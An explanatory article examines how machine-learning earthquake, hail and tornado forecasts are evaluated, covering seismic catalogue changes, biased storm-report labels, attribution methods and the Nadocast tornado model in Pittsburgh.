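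Keeping both earthquakes out of the training data was a sound precaution. But the 80% figure was the probability of a major earthquake within 30 days, and none occurred at Anchorage in the first 30 days. If the figure stayed near 80%, the forecast failed for the second 30 days too. A well-calibrated 80% forecast would fail twice in a row only 4% of the time. The model may have detected something unusual, but an emergency manager could not have treated 80% as the actual chance of a major earthquake in the next 30 days.

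The number of similar alarms not followed by an earthquake matters just as much, because false alarms easily outnumber correct ones when the hazard is this rare.

Hubbard and Bradley, who had disputed the GPS signal, reviewed the paper in September 2024. In their headline, they asked whether the model predicts large earthquakes and answered, "Maybe not." That December they discussed other machine-learning forecasts and predicted that those methods would not hold up either. Bradley had already told Owen, when discussing the GPS study, that it is unsurprising to find apparent precursors in hindsight. The hard part is telling which ones really signal a coming large earthquake.

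### When the catalogue changes but the Earth does not

A model trained on very small earthquakes also depends on how well the seismic network detects them. A catalogue contains virtually every earthquake above a certain magnitude, but smaller ones only if they happened near a station or at a quiet moment.

The number of earthquakes rises steeply as magnitude falls. The Gutenberg–Richter law describes this:

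number of earthquakes of magnitude m or more = 10^(a − b·m)

Here a depends on how active the region is, and b is usually close to 1. With b equal to 1, there are ten times as many earthquakes above magnitude 1 as above magnitude 2. A small improvement in detection therefore adds many entries. Take a region with 100 earthquakes a month of magnitude 1.5 or more, and suppose for simplicity that the network records everything above its limit and nothing below:

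| Smallest magnitude recorded | Earthquakes in the catalogue each month |
|---|---|
| 2.0 | 32 |
| 1.5 | 100 |
| 1.2 | 200 |
| 1.0 | 316 |

If new stations lower the detection limit from magnitude 1.5 to 1.2, the monthly count of recorded earthquakes doubles, and all the additional earthquakes are below magnitude 1.5. A model that detects surges of tiny earthquakes would flag one, although nothing in the ground had changed.

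Such changes have occurred in real catalogues. *Clustering Analysis of Seismicity in the Anatolian Region* found that the time between recorded earthquakes in and around Turkey shortened from 1990 to 2010 because the network improved. There are several other ways to produce the same effect:

- **New software.** Learned detectors find smaller earthquakes than human analysts do, especially in noisy places such as cities, according to Understanding AI's *How AI is shaking up the study of earthquakes*. They can also lose some. *Pervasive Label Errors in Seismological Machine Learning Datasets* reports that learned detectors missed up to 10% of the known earthquakes in routine catalogues.
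- **A new magnitude formula.** If an agency changes its formula and every magnitude rises by 0.1, the number above any fixed threshold increases by 26%.
- **Background noise.** Traffic, wind and machinery hide small earthquakes, so the count can rise at night or on a public holiday.
- **Other sources of vibration.** Zali, Martínez-Garzón and colleagues (2025), in *Low-frequency tremor-like episodes before the 2023 MW 7.8 Türkiye earthquake*, linked the episodes in their title to cement quarrying.

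The people who keep records can bias other archives too, as "Storm reports as training data" shows for hail and tornadoes.

The usual remedy is to delete every earthquake below the magnitude at which the catalogue is reliably complete. If that magnitude is 1.5 or higher, this would also delete most of the activity that Girona and Drymoni consider important. A better check would rebuild the catalogue from the original recordings, using the same stations and software throughout. If the surge remained, a change in the network could not explain it. A quicker check would compare the date of the surge with the network's maintenance log. It would also compare the locations of any new stations with the 15% to 25% of the region that looked abnormal.

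A single upgrade could hardly explain both results, because Alaska and southern California have different seismic networks and the anomalies began at different times. Two unrelated changes could explain them, particularly if such changes are frequent. Girona and Drymoni have said that anyone using the method in a new region must first retrain it on that region's records. Retraining would also be sensible after a major change to a region's seismic network.

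### The weekly forecasts in China

The third claim came from a competition. A group at Peking University has installed a network of hundreds of sensor stations in China, called AETA, to record electromagnetic disturbances and sounds in the ground. Most of the stations are in Sichuan and Yunnan. Every Sunday, competitors had to forecast whether an earthquake of magnitude 3.5 or more would strike within a large area of south-west China in the coming week, and if so, where and how strong it would be.

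A team led by Yangkang Chen at the University of Texas at Austin used data from 150 stations. Communications of the ACM's *Can We Predict Earthquakes?* describes the method:

1. Every ten minutes, the software computes 95 features of the signals. Over a week, that adds up to almost 100,000 numbers.
2. Principal component analysis, a standard way to compress data, replaces them with a smaller set that preserves most of the variation.
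3. A random forest, in which many decision trees vote, determines whether an earthquake will occur in the next week. A second model estimates its magnitude.

*An AI-Assisted Real-Time Earthquake Forecasting Case Study in China* (Chen, Saad and colleagues, 2024) reports just over 120 earthquakes in the training data. With so few earthquakes and 100,000 features, some features are certain to match the earthquakes by coincidence. Even if every feature were noise, about 100 would show a link with earthquakes that has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of arising by luck. Compressing the data reduces this risk but does not remove it, because the method keeps the largest variations whether or not they are related to earthquakes.

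According to UT Austin's *AI-Driven Earthquake Forecasting Shows Promise in Trials*, the system correctly predicted 70% of earthquakes a week ahead. The announcement also lists 14 successful predictions, one missed earthquake and eight false warnings. By those counts, the system predicted 93% of earthquakes (14 of 15) and 64% of its warnings were correct (14 of 22), neither of which matches the reported 70%.

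The figures fit together if 70% is the share of *weeks* that the system got right. The trial lasted 30 weeks. Xie, Yong and colleagues (2022), in *Weekly earthquake prediction in a region of China*, members of the group that runs AETA, count 15 weeks with a qualifying earthquake and 15 without between April and October 2021, which was probably the same period. That leaves seven quiet weeks in which the Texas system correctly gave no alarm:

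| | Earthquake that week | No earthquake |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 14 | 8 |
| No alarm | 1 | 7 |

The system was right in 14 + 7 = 21 of 30 weeks, or exactly 70%.

The announcement also credits the team with first place out of 600. Bureau of Economic Geology's *Bureau Team Wins International Earthquake Forecasting Competition* (2023) reports that the team placed second in 2021 and first in 2022. Capgemini, a partner in the competition, names another team, WALKTREE, as the 2021 winner in *Using data to predict earthquakes*. The announcement seems to combine the 2021 forecasts with the 2022 ranking.

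### How many hits would luck produce?

Fourteen hits out of 22 alarms could be remarkable or ordinary, depending on how often a qualifying earthquake occurs anyway. The number of hits to expect from luck is

number of alarms × share of weeks with a qualifying earthquake in the alarm area

If such an earthquake occurs in one week in ten, 22 random alarms would score about 2 hits, and 14 would be extraordinary. At one week in two, they would score about 11. Xie and colleagues counted earthquakes in 15 weeks out of 30, so the second rate applies to the trial as long as an earthquake anywhere in the region counts as a hit.

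Fourteen is still better than 11. If someone scattered 22 alarms at random over the 30 weeks, the chance of at least 14 hits would be about 1.8%. But if 600 teams did this, we would expect ten or eleven of them to do at least this well. Far fewer teams may have submitted forecasts every week, which would make the result more impressive.

The comparison also has to include location. The target region is about 1,330 by 880 km, and a circle with a radius of 200 miles (320 km) covers more than a quarter of it. If the earthquakes were spread evenly and every hit had to fall within such a circle, luck would produce only about 3 hits, and 14 would be strong evidence of skill. But the real earthquakes are clustered, so an alarm centred on the busiest area would get more than 3 hits by luck.

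According to the announcement, the 14 earthquakes were within about 200 miles of the forecasts, but Chen and colleagues write of a "distance error close to 200 miles", which sounds like an average rather than a maximum. A forecaster who always chose the middle of the region would have an average error of about 270 miles if the earthquakes were spread evenly, and probably less with real ones. An average error of 200 miles would show little skill in predicting location.

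The magnitudes were also easier to forecast than they look. Chen and colleagues report an error below 0.5. By the Gutenberg–Richter law, about two-thirds of earthquakes above magnitude 3.5 are below 4.0, so always guessing 3.8 would give an average error of about 0.3.

Other results from the same network need the same comparison. Xie and colleagues report that their method was right in 73% of 91 weeks. Their other figures imply that about 60 of those weeks had an earthquake, so a rule that always forecast one would have been right about 66% of the time. They also chose the alarm threshold using the same 91 weeks, which favours the method. eTurboNews' *Can China soon predict earthquakes* reports that all the top ten teams in 2020 exceeded 70%.

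Capgemini reports 88% daily accuracy for WALKTREE but doesn't define "daily accuracy". *Time Series and Non-Time Series Models of Earthquake Prediction* counts 206 earthquakes above magnitude 3.5 in the region in four years, or about one a week. If they struck independently, about 87% of days would have had none, and a rule that never forecast an earthquake would have been right on all of those days.

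A fairer baseline would account for clustering. The simplest version forecasts an earthquake next week if one happened this week. It needs no electromagnetic sensors, and if it matched the 70%, the sensors would have added nothing to the yes-or-no forecast.

USGS told Communications of the ACM that it was too soon to tell whether the work was a breakthrough. Sergey Fomel, a member of the Texas team, agreed that it is hard to know how well the results would carry over to other regions. The work has little practical value for an emergency manager in any case, because an earthquake of magnitude 3.5 seldom causes damage and a warning that covers a circle 400 miles across is too vague to justify closing anything.

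### Testing on earthquakes that have not happened

The Chinese competition's one great strength was that teams submitted their forecasts before each week began, and the organisers scored them afterwards. Most earlier studies were retrospective, so the researchers already knew which earthquakes had happened and could keep adjusting a model until it fitted them.

A pseudoprospective test falls between the two. The developer trains a model only on data up to a past date, forecasts the following period, then moves the date forward and repeats. *Design and Implementation of a 25-Yr Pseudoprospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in China* (2025) applies this method to 25 years. The method produces many forecasts quickly and prevents the simplest kind of leakage from future data. But the developer still knows which large earthquakes happened and may discard designs that miss them. The past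 data may also include corrections made later.

For a prospective test, the developer and an independent tester should settle the following before the first forecast:

- the region, period, depth and magnitude range;
- the catalogue that will decide which earthquakes occurred, and what happens if the agency later revises a magnitude;
- the exact version of the model, including any schedule for retraining it;
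- the score, and the baseline that the model has to beat.

The test also has to run long enough to distinguish skill from luck. Suppose 64% of the Texas system's alarms are right in the long run, compared with 50% by chance. A new trial would need about 80 alarms to have a good chance of showing the difference, which would take about two years at the pace of the first trial. Major earthquakes are so much rarer that a test in one region could take centuries. Testers can pool results from many regions, provided that the model and its rules are the same everywhere.

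Girona and Drymoni planned to test their algorithm in near-real time. A list of all its alarms, including those not followed by an earthquake, would be much more informative than another large earthquake that it appears to have forecast.

### The statistical model to beat

The standard baseline for short-term earthquake forecasts is ETAS, short for epidemic-type aftershock sequence. It rests on the idea that every earthquake can trigger others, which can trigger more, much as an infection spreads. The expected number of earthquakes per day at time t is

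rate(t) = μ + Σᵢ K · e^(α(mᵢ − m₀)) ÷ (t − tᵢ + c)ᵖ

- **μ** is the background rate, from earthquakes that no earlier one triggered.
- **The sum** adds a contribution from every past earthquake i, which had magnitude mᵢ and happened at time tᵢ.
- **K and α** set how many aftershocks an earthquake triggers and how quickly that number grows with magnitude. The smallest magnitude that the model includes is m₀.
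- **c and p** set how quickly the aftershocks die away.

With the values from Mignan and Broccardo's simulations, a magnitude 6 earthquake directly triggers aftershocks of magnitude 3 or more at a rate of about 36 per day after one day, 3 per day after ten days and one every four days after 100 days. In versions of the model that forecast location too, the rate also falls with distance from the earthquake.

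A neural point process replaces this formula with a neural network, which learns from the catalogue how past earthquakes change the rate of future ones. In principle, it could find patterns that ETAS leaves out. *EarthquakeNPP* (2024) tested five such models against ETAS on Californian catalogues covering 1971 to 2021, and none outperformed ETAS.

One of the scores in that comparison, the log-likelihood, can be written as

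score = Σ ln(forecast rate at the time and place of each earthquake) − total number of earthquakes forecast

The first term raises a model's score for forecasting a high rate where earthquakes occurred, and the second lowers it for forecasting too many earthquakes. Suppose a model forecasts ten earthquakes and ten occur. Doubling its forecast rate everywhere would raise the first term by 10 × ln 2, or 6.9, but the second term would subtract another 10 from the score. A model therefore can't improve its score by giving alarms everywhere, as it could on a test that counts only hits.

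Work from 2025 and 2026 has not clearly overturned this result. Physics Today's *The pursuit of reliable earthquake forecasting* (2025) still describes ETAS models as the standard for short-term forecasting, though they struggle with large, infrequent earthquakes. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (2025) is optimistic about learned models, but it presents better forecasts as a future result of combining AI with geophysical knowledge. In May 2026, Karimpouli, Martínez-Garzón and colleagues published a new claim in *Nature Communications*. Their paper, *Preparatory phase of large earthquakes illuminated by unsupervised categorization*, used an algorithm that groups catalogue features without labels. Because the features come from a catalogue, the history of the seismic network matters here too.

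ETAS is also sensitive to missing earthquakes. In the first hours after a large earthquake, overlapping waves hide many of the smaller aftershocks, and a model that relies on the incomplete catalogue may forecast too few aftershocks. Emergency managers need forecasts most urgently in those hours, so a seismologist should check how complete the catalogue is before passing on a low number from either kind of model.

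## Storm reports as training data

"Neural networks that forecast earthquakes" describes how changes in instruments can change earthquake catalogues. Archives of hail, wind and tornadoes depend more on people, because most entries come from someone who saw the storm or its damage and reported it. A model trained on such an archive therefore learns a mix of where severe storms occur and where people report them.

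In the United States, a thunderstorm counts as severe if it produces a tornado, hail at least 1 inch (2.5 cm) across, or gusts of at least 50 knots (58 mph). Local National Weather Service (NWS) offices collect reports from trained spotters, police, emergency managers, the public and weather stations. A federal data centre publishes them in *Storm Data*, which the NWS Storm Prediction Center uses to build a national database. Damaging wind accounts for more than 15,000 reports a year, about two-thirds of the total, according to Climate Central (2025).

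NWS also uses the reports to score its warnings. A severe thunderstorm warning counts as a hit if someone reports severe weather inside the warned area while the warning is in force. Offices therefore have a reason to look for reports where they have issued warnings, and to record values that reach the threshold.

*Using Machine Learning to Calibrate Storm-Scale Probabilistic Guidance of Severe Weather Hazards* (2020) labels each forecast storm by whether its track contains a report of a tornado, severe hail or severe wind. The paper acknowledges that these reports are error-prone but calls them the best available record of individual hazards.

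### Where, when and how people report

Allen and Tippett (2015), in *The Characteristics of United States Hail Reports*, examined 266,282 hail reports from 1955 to 2014. The reports cluster around cities such as Denver and Dallas. In the Texas Panhandle they follow roads and towns, with little relation to the weather conditions that favour hail. A single office can also affect the number of reports. Between 1985 and 1994, the area around the office in Shreveport, Louisiana, had as many reports as Oklahoma, but the number then fell back to a much lower level. Tornado reports also cluster along roads and in cities, as McGovern, Ebert-Uphoff and colleagues (2021) show in *The Need for Ethical, Responsible, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence for Environmental Sciences*.

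For *High-Resolution Hail Observations*, Blair, Laflin and colleagues sent teams in specially protected vehicles into 73 hailstorms on the Great Plains between 2011 and 2015 to find out what the *Storm Data* archive misses. The teams withheld nearly all their measurements from the NWS offices to keep the two records independent. *Storm Data* had no hail report for 32% of the storms. For one storm in rural Oklahoma, it had 11 reports of severe hail, while the teams had 247 measurements. In the 50 storms in both records, the median largest hailstone was 1.75 inches in *Storm Data* and 2.25 inches in the teams' data.

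Hail is also less likely to be reported at night, because large hailstones are harder to see in the dark and most people are asleep. Hail itself peaks in the late afternoon, so a model that takes the hour as an input cannot easily separate daily changes in hail from daily changes in reporting.

Reported hail sizes are rounded because people compare the stones with familiar objects. The chart in the National Weather Service's *Reporting Hail Size* lists a quarter at 1.00 inch, a golf ball at 1.75, a hen's egg at 2.00 and a tennis ball at 2.50. A 2.3-inch stone falls between two entries, so an observer using the chart has to report it as either a hen's egg or a tennis ball.

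Wind speeds are even less reliable. Edwards, Allen and Carbin analysed 150,423 gusts from 2006 to 2015 in *Reliability and Climatological Impacts of Convective Wind Estimations*, and about 90% of them were estimates. Of the estimates, 54,229 were exactly 50 knots and only 366 were 51 knots, a drop that no storm could produce. Many of these numbers come from people who did not feel the wind, because NWS rules require a speed for every report of wind damage. Tirone, Gallus and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Machine Learning Tool to Provide Probabilities* that fallen trees often get an estimate of at least 50 knots, which is enough to verify a warning. An old or diseased tree can fall in a much weaker wind.

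People who feel the wind tend to overestimate its speed. In a wind-chamber experiment with 76 people, a 60 mph wind felt like 75 mph, or 1.25 times its true speed. Edwards and colleagues calculated that dividing every estimate in the archive by 1.25 would leave only 7% of them severe. That correction is probably too large, because trained spotters are fairly accurate and speeds estimated from fallen trees don't depend on how the wind felt. Reliance on estimates also varies by region. South Carolina has 78 estimated gusts for each measured one, while Utah and Nevada have more measured gusts than estimated ones.

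Reporting practice has changed over time. Allen and Tippett cite a tenfold increase in severe hail reports between 1979 and 2012, little of which the weather explains. The number of days with hail showed no national trend over the last 25 years of their data. In 2010, the NWS raised the threshold for severe hail from 0.75 to 1 inch. Reports of smaller hail became much rarer, but reports of hail of at least 1 inch increased. Allen and Tippett suspect that people began recording hail as a quarter to half an inch larger than they would have before. A model trained on reports from before 2010 and tested on later ones would seem to forecast too little severe hail, even if the storms had stayed the same.

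Some entries are false. McGovern and colleagues show a map from mPING, a public weather-reporting app, on which someone had entered wind reports along Alabama's entire border.

The same problem affects other hazards. *Examining Data Imbalance in Crowdsourced Reports for Improving Flash Flood Situational Awareness* (2022) compared three records of flooding around Houston during Tropical Storm Imelda. Calls to the city's non-emergency line had a similar pattern to federal damage records. Reports from the driving app Waze had many additional clusters, so a model trained on them might learn mainly where people drive.

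### Two counties with the same hail

Suppose two counties each have 100 thunderstorm days, 20 of them with hail. In County A, which contains a city, people report 90% of the hailstorms. In County B, which is mostly ranchland, they report 30%. The archive therefore has 18 hail days for A and 6 for B, so a model trained on it computes three times the risk for A.

A test against the same archive makes the error look correct. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for hail and 0 for no hail, so a lower score is better.

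| | Model trained on reports | Model with the true risk |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for County A | 18% | 20% |
| Forecast for County B | 6% | 20% |
| Brier score against the reports | 0.102 | 0.112 |
| Brier score against the actual hail | 0.170 | 0.160 |

The wrong model scores better against the reports. It also looks perfectly calibrated, because a report follows 6% of its 6% forecasts. Testing the models on next year's storms would not help, since those reports will have the same gaps. An emergency manager in County B who relies on the wrong model, and moves vehicles under cover when the chance of hail reaches 10%, would never move them.

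Dividing the reports by population seems an obvious remedy, but it can reverse the error. Suppose that each person near a hailstorm has a 5% chance of reporting it. With 45 people nearby, the chance of at least one report is

1 − 0.95⁴⁵ ≈ 90%

With 7 people, the chance that a storm enters the archive is about 30%. Dividing by population gives 18 ÷ 45 = 0.40 for County A and 6 ÷ 7 = 0.86 for County B, which makes County B look about twice as dangerous. One report is enough to put a storm in the archive, so each additional person raises the chance of an entry by less than the one before. Allen and Tippett also advise against correcting for population alone, because roads and storm chasers affect the number of hail reports too.

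If the developer knew the reporting rates, dividing the report counts by them would give the true number of storms, since 18 ÷ 0.9 and 6 ÷ 0.3 are both 20. But the rates are rarely known, and they vary with the hour and the size of the hail. The correction is also imprecise where there are few reports. With 20 storms and a 30% reporting rate, County B could easily have had 4 reports or 8, and the corrected total would then be about 13 or 27.

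Another common remedy is to count hail days instead of reports. Allen and Tippett count each hail day once per 80 by 80 km square, however many people report hail. This reduces the national peak from 32 reports a year to 8 hail days and stops one storm over a city from counting many times. Counting days cannot recover a storm that nobody reported, and it would leave the counts of 18 and 6 unchanged.

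Forecasters learn from the same archive. Blair and colleagues compared the hail sizes in NWS warnings with their own measurements and found that the warned sizes were usually too small. Updated warnings tended to match the incoming reports, which were also too small. If a forecaster and a learned model agree on hail size, it may be partly because both have used the same reports.

### Estimating whether a reported wind was severe

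A developer can try to correct the labels before training. Iowa State University's *Chasing storm data* (2019) announced a three-year project, funded by a $650,000 federal grant, to do this for wind reports. The resulting tool estimates the probability that an archived report came from a wind of at least 50 knots, but it does not forecast wind.

In *A machine learning approach to mitigate problems with estimated winds*, Gallus, Tirone and colleagues (2023) trained six types of model to tell severe winds from weaker ones, using about 20,000 reports with measured speeds from 2007 to 2017. The inputs were the date, time and place, the written description, the population density, the elevation and 31 measures of the weather near the storm. The best model, which combines the outputs of others, reached an AUC of 0.90, so it ranked a severe wind above a weaker one about 90% of the time.

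Its Brier score was about 0.1, which is harder to judge without a baseline. If half the winds in a test were severe, always answering 50% would score 0.25. If 90% were severe, always answering 90% would score 0.09, slightly better than the tool.

For reports of exactly 50 knots, the tool gave an average probability of 81% to the measured ones and 57% to the estimated ones. The measured winds had reached the threshold, so a perfect tool would have given them 100%. If the tool also gives an average of 81% to estimated reports that were truly severe, and 0% to the rest, then 57 ÷ 81, or about 70%, of the estimated reports were truly severe. The tool surely gives weaker winds more than 0%, so the true share would be lower.

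That calculation assumes the tool works equally well on measured and estimated gusts, which is uncertain. Measured gusts are most common from the southern Plains to the Great Lakes, while estimates are concentrated further east. The archive also contains few weak winds for the tool to learn from. Edwards and colleagues found only 124 gusts below 50 knots in ten years of data. More recently, many of the measured gusts below 50 knots have come from the area covered by one NWS office, in Columbia, South Carolina. A tool that takes location as an input could learn that reports from there are usually weak, whatever the storm was like. Gallus and colleagues report that the tool's probabilities were reliable when the test included a separate set of weaker winds.

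A developer could use the tool's probability as the training label instead of a plain "severe". This would reduce the influence of doubtful reports, but it would not add storms missing from the archive.

### Labels from radar and lightning sensors

Radar can supply labels for places where nobody lives. *From Radar to Risk* (2025) describes a hail database for Austria that estimates the largest hailstone in each square kilometre from radar data. The researchers kept a hail signal only if tracking software had found an active thunderstorm at that spot. They compared the estimated hailstone sizes with reports from within 2 km.

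During one severe radar malfunction, the software identified most of the area covered by the radar as a single thunderstorm with severe hail. Checking whether there had been a storm that day would not have exposed the fault, because a small thunderstorm was present at the time. A limit on the plausible size of a storm might have exposed it.

The radar also tended to show larger hail than people had reported. McGovern and colleagues say that radar-based data are known to overestimate hail size, but the measurements on the Great Plains showed that American observers often report sizes that are too small. Both errors could contribute to the gap, so a developer who adjusts the radar sizes to match the reports may build the observers' error into the new labels.

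If a model's inputs and labels come from the same radar, a malfunction puts false hail in both, and the model scores well for reproducing it. Because of this common-mode problem, at least some of the test labels should come from another source. Radar coverage is also uneven, and McGovern and colleagues warn that gaps in the US network can leave some populations under-represented in training data.

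Ehrensperger, Simon and colleagues avoided human reports by training a neural network on records from Austria's lightning detection network, whose sensors also work at night and in unpopulated areas. But many thunderstorms produce no large hail, so a model of lightning cannot replace a model of hail.

### Shuffling one input at a time

If the labels may be biased, a reviewer will want to know which inputs the model relies on. Permutation importance measures this in four steps:

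1. Score the trained model on test data.
2. Shuffle the values of one input among the test cases, so that each case gets another case's value, and leave everything else alone.
3. Score the model again, without retraining it.
4. Repeat the shuffle several times and average the loss of skill.

Flora, Potvin and colleagues cover methods for explaining learned models in *A Machine Learning Explainability Tutorial for Atmospheric Sciences*.

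In the two-county example, the model's only input is the county. Shuffling that input makes a day in either county equally likely to get the 18% or the 6% forecast. The Brier score against the reports worsens from 0.102 to 0.109, so the county appears to be a useful input. The score against the actual hail stays at 0.170. Permutation importance therefore measures how much an input helps to predict the *labels*. If population density ranks high in a hail model, the reviewer should suspect the reports, because hail does not fall more often where more people live.

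A low rank is weaker evidence. Population and road density are closely related, so if a model uses both, shuffling one leaves most of the information available in the other. Each can look unimportant even though the model depends heavily on the pair. Shuffling them together reveals this dependence. Shuffling can also create impossible weather, such as midsummer heat on a midwinter date, and the model's response to such a case means little.

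### Attribution maps

Many storm models take an image, such as a radar scan, as input. An attribution map colours each pixel according to how much it affected the model's output for that one image. Several methods produce these maps, and they do not all measure the same thing.

One method maps the slope, which is how much the output would change if the pixel's value rose slightly. Another estimates the pixel's contribution compared with a baseline, such as a blank image:

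contribution = (pixel value − baseline value) × slope

Suppose a model computes 0.5 × rain + 2 × wind, with rain at 10 and wind at 0.5. The slopes are 0.5 for rain and 2 for wind, so a slope map highlights the wind. Compared with a baseline of zero, rain contributes 5 and wind contributes 1, so a contribution map highlights the rain, and both maps are correct. If the baseline is instead an average storm in which rain is also 10, the rain contributes nothing.

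The slope can also mislead when a model is nearly certain. Most models convert their result into a probability with an S-shaped curve, whose steepness at probability p is proportional to p × (1 − p). That product is 0.25 when p is 50% but only about 0.01 when p is 99%, so the slope map for a nearly certain forecast may be almost blank, even though the result depended on the pixels it covers.

Contribution maps can miss empty areas that a network used. A strong rotating thunderstorm often has a pocket of weak radar echo enclosed by strong echo, and forecasters use that pocket as evidence of a dangerous storm. A network may learn to use it too. But if the baseline is a blank image, pixels with a value of zero get a contribution of exactly zero, so the pocket may not appear on the map.

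### Tests with a known answer

With a real storm, nobody knows what the correct map would look like. *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* (2021) gets around this with artificial climate data. The quantity to predict is a sum in which each input has its own separate term:

output = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃) + …

Each input's correct contribution is then its own term. The researchers trained a neural network on the data and compared the maps from several methods with the known answer.

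*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) does the same for image networks, using pictures of circular and square frames. Pixels in a circle should raise the probability of one class, and pixels in a square should lower it. A method that shows only the strength of an effect makes circles and squares look alike. In a hail forecast, a map made with such a method could highlight a layer of warm air that melts hailstones, and a forecaster might mistake it for a reason to expect hail.

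A map in such a test can also be wrong because the network has not learned the rule that generated the data. The comparison is therefore fair only when the network's predictions are almost perfect, and small differences will remain even then.

Real storms are harder to explain than a sum of separate terms. Large hail usually needs both unstable air and winds that change with height. Suppose the output is the product of these two factors, 3 and 4, which is 12. Setting either to zero removes all 12, so the two effects add up to 24, twice the actual output. Any rule for dividing the 12 between them is partly a matter of choice, so two sound methods can give different maps.

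### What an explanation can reveal

Explanations are most useful for finding a model that relies on something it should not:

| Finding | Possible cause | Follow-up check |
|---|---|---|
| A bright strip along the edge of the map | The software fills the space beyond the edge with zeros | Shift the image slightly and see whether the forecast changes |
| Spokes or rings centred on the radar | Interference or a malfunction | Blank out the suspect pixels, or use a neighbouring radar |
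| A station number or elevation ranks high | The model uses it to identify the place and its reporting habits | Retrain without it, then test on places left out of training |

Deleting the station number may not be enough. If each station has a different elevation, the model can identify the station from that.

Changing an input directly is often more informative than a map. McGovern and colleagues describe a network trained to forecast tornadoes from radar images and other data. They expected the tornado probability to fall when they added random noise to the images of radar reflectivity, which show where rain and hail are, but it stayed high even when the image was mostly noise. The network may have relied on its other inputs, which could be reasonable, but a forecaster would need to know that a failed radar image might not lower the probability.

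An implausible map is much stronger evidence that a model is wrong than a plausible map is that the model is right. Suppose the hail model for the two counties also uses radar images, and its maps highlight the core of the storm, where a meteorologist would look. The model can still give County B a third of County A's risk, because the map shows how the model reached 6%, not whether 6% is right. *Insights from Machine Learning-Based Forecasts of Convective Hazards and Environments* (Mazurek, 2025) examines how closely machine-learning storm forecasts match atmospheric physics. That comparison can expose an absurd rule, but a model that follows sensible physics can still learn the wrong frequency from incomplete reports.

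To check the frequency, someone has to measure hail where few people report it. Over 100 thunderstorm days in County B, the model would predict about 6 days with hail, but a field team or a set of automatic hail sensors would find about 20. If the true risk were 6%, the chance of finding that many would be less than 1 in 100,000.

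## The tornado forecasts that Pittsburgh forecasters doubted

Forecasters have good reasons to doubt a model trained on incomplete storm reports, but that doubt can lead them to dismiss a real hazard. In May 2024, forecasters at the NWS office in Pittsburgh saw nothing in the weather data to support a machine-learned tornado forecast, but tornadoes followed twice within a week.

### What happened in Pittsburgh

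Two days ahead, the model, Nadocast, gave about a 3% to 5% chance of tornadoes southwest of the city, and the chance seemed to rise as the day approached. Matthew Kramar, the office's science and operations officer, told Oliver Morrison, a reporter for Pittsburgh's Public Source, that he and his colleagues thought the forecast must be "out to lunch". Three tornadoes struck on 11 May. On 17 May, after Nadocast had again shown a small chance, six struck. Kramar now thinks the office should probably have issued some kind of alert.

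He now looks at the AI map after finishing his own analysis. If the two agree, he is more confident in his reasoning, and if they differ, he asks why. On 29 April 2026 the atmosphere looked "eerily similar" to May 2024, and Kramar said that this time the office understood the models better and was prepared.

The forecast gave a 4% chance of a tornado, so it was reasonable to expect a quiet day in May 2024, but it was a mistake to treat the chance as zero. Kramar said the forecast risk was hundreds of times the average. If "hundreds" means 200, the average is 0.02%, or one tornado day in about 14 years. The Storm Prediction Center, the NWS centre that issues national outlooks for severe storms, draws its lowest tornado contour at 2%.

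A public warning would have been excessive. Paul Markowski, a tornado researcher at Penn State, told Morrison that about 80% of tornado warnings are false alarms for the people who receive them. If an office issued a warning for every 4% forecast, 96% of those warnings would be false alarms. A smaller response, such as adding a forecaster to the shift, can make sense at 4%.

The forecasters' failure to see anything worrying was also evidence, but probably weak evidence. Suppose that the 4% is right on average, and that forecasters see nothing worrying before half of tornado days and before 90% of quiet days. These figures are invented. By the odds rule from "How a forecast can mistake a fault or a coincidence for a hazard", the odds become

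(4 ÷ 96) × (0.50 ÷ 0.90) = 0.023

which is a chance of about 2.3%. To bring it down to 0.2%, the forecasters would have to overlook fewer than 1 in 20 tornado days. That is a demanding standard, because tornadoes form in the lowest part of the atmosphere, where measurements are scarce.

### How Nadocast works

Nadocast began as a personal project of Brian Hempel, then a doctoral student at the University of Chicago. It uses the output of conventional, physics-based weather models to compute how likely a tornado is.

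Duda, in *Nadocast*, a thread on the storm chasers' forum Stormtrack, compared several of its maps from June 2021 with official outlooks and found most of them better. He had picked forecasts that impressed him, so the comparison says little about the average day. Hempel joined the thread and explained that Nadocast uses gradient-boosted decision trees, with more than 10,000 predictors from four weather-model systems. In outline, the method works like this:

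1. The developer collects past weather-model forecasts for many places and times, and labels each case by whether a tornado occurred nearby.
2. A decision tree sorts the cases with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the wind changes by more than a certain amount with height. Each final group gets an adjustment up or down.
3. A second tree learns to correct the errors that the first one left, a third corrects what remains, and so on.
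4. The software adds up the adjustments and converts the total into a probability. The developer then calibrates the probabilities against observed frequencies.

Before that last calibration, the calculation is

ln(odds of a tornado) = starting value + s × (tree 1 + tree 2 + tree 3 + …)

where s is a small number that stops any single tree from having too much influence. Adding logarithms multiplies the odds. To get from an average risk of 0.02% to 4%, the trees together have to multiply the odds by about 208.

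Hempel wrote that he wanted to cut the predictors to a few hundred, but that using more tended to work as well or better. A forecaster can examine perhaps a few dozen maps, and so may miss a combination of conditions that raises Nadocast's probability. But with 10,000 predictors, some will also match past tornadoes by coincidence. The May 2024 forecasts could have come from a real pattern or from a coincidental match, and the tornadoes alone do not show which.

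### The published test

*Formulation and Evaluation of a Calibrated Tornado Forecast Guidance Ensemble* (Jahn, Smith and colleagues) compared Nadocast with four other methods of computing tornado probabilities, and with the average of all five. It used forecasts from May 2022 to April 2023, before the Pittsburgh case. A forecast for a point counted as verified if at least one tornado occurred within 40 km (25 miles) of that point during the 24-hour period.

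Nadocast did best of the five methods. Its AUC, which measures ranking, was 0.929, compared with 0.912 for the five-method average. On a measure that combines the hit rate with the share of alarms that are right, Nadocast scored 0.161 and the average scored 0.138. Nearly 100 forecasters and researchers also rated the maps for 19 days in spring 2023, and they gave Nadocast and the five-method average the highest marks.

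For an office faced with a 4% forecast, calibration matters more than ranking. Jahn and colleagues found that Nadocast's probabilities of 10% or less were slightly too high. But they tested only the 130 days with at least one tornado somewhere in the continental US. They left out the other 235 days of the year, when no tornado followed any forecast above zero.

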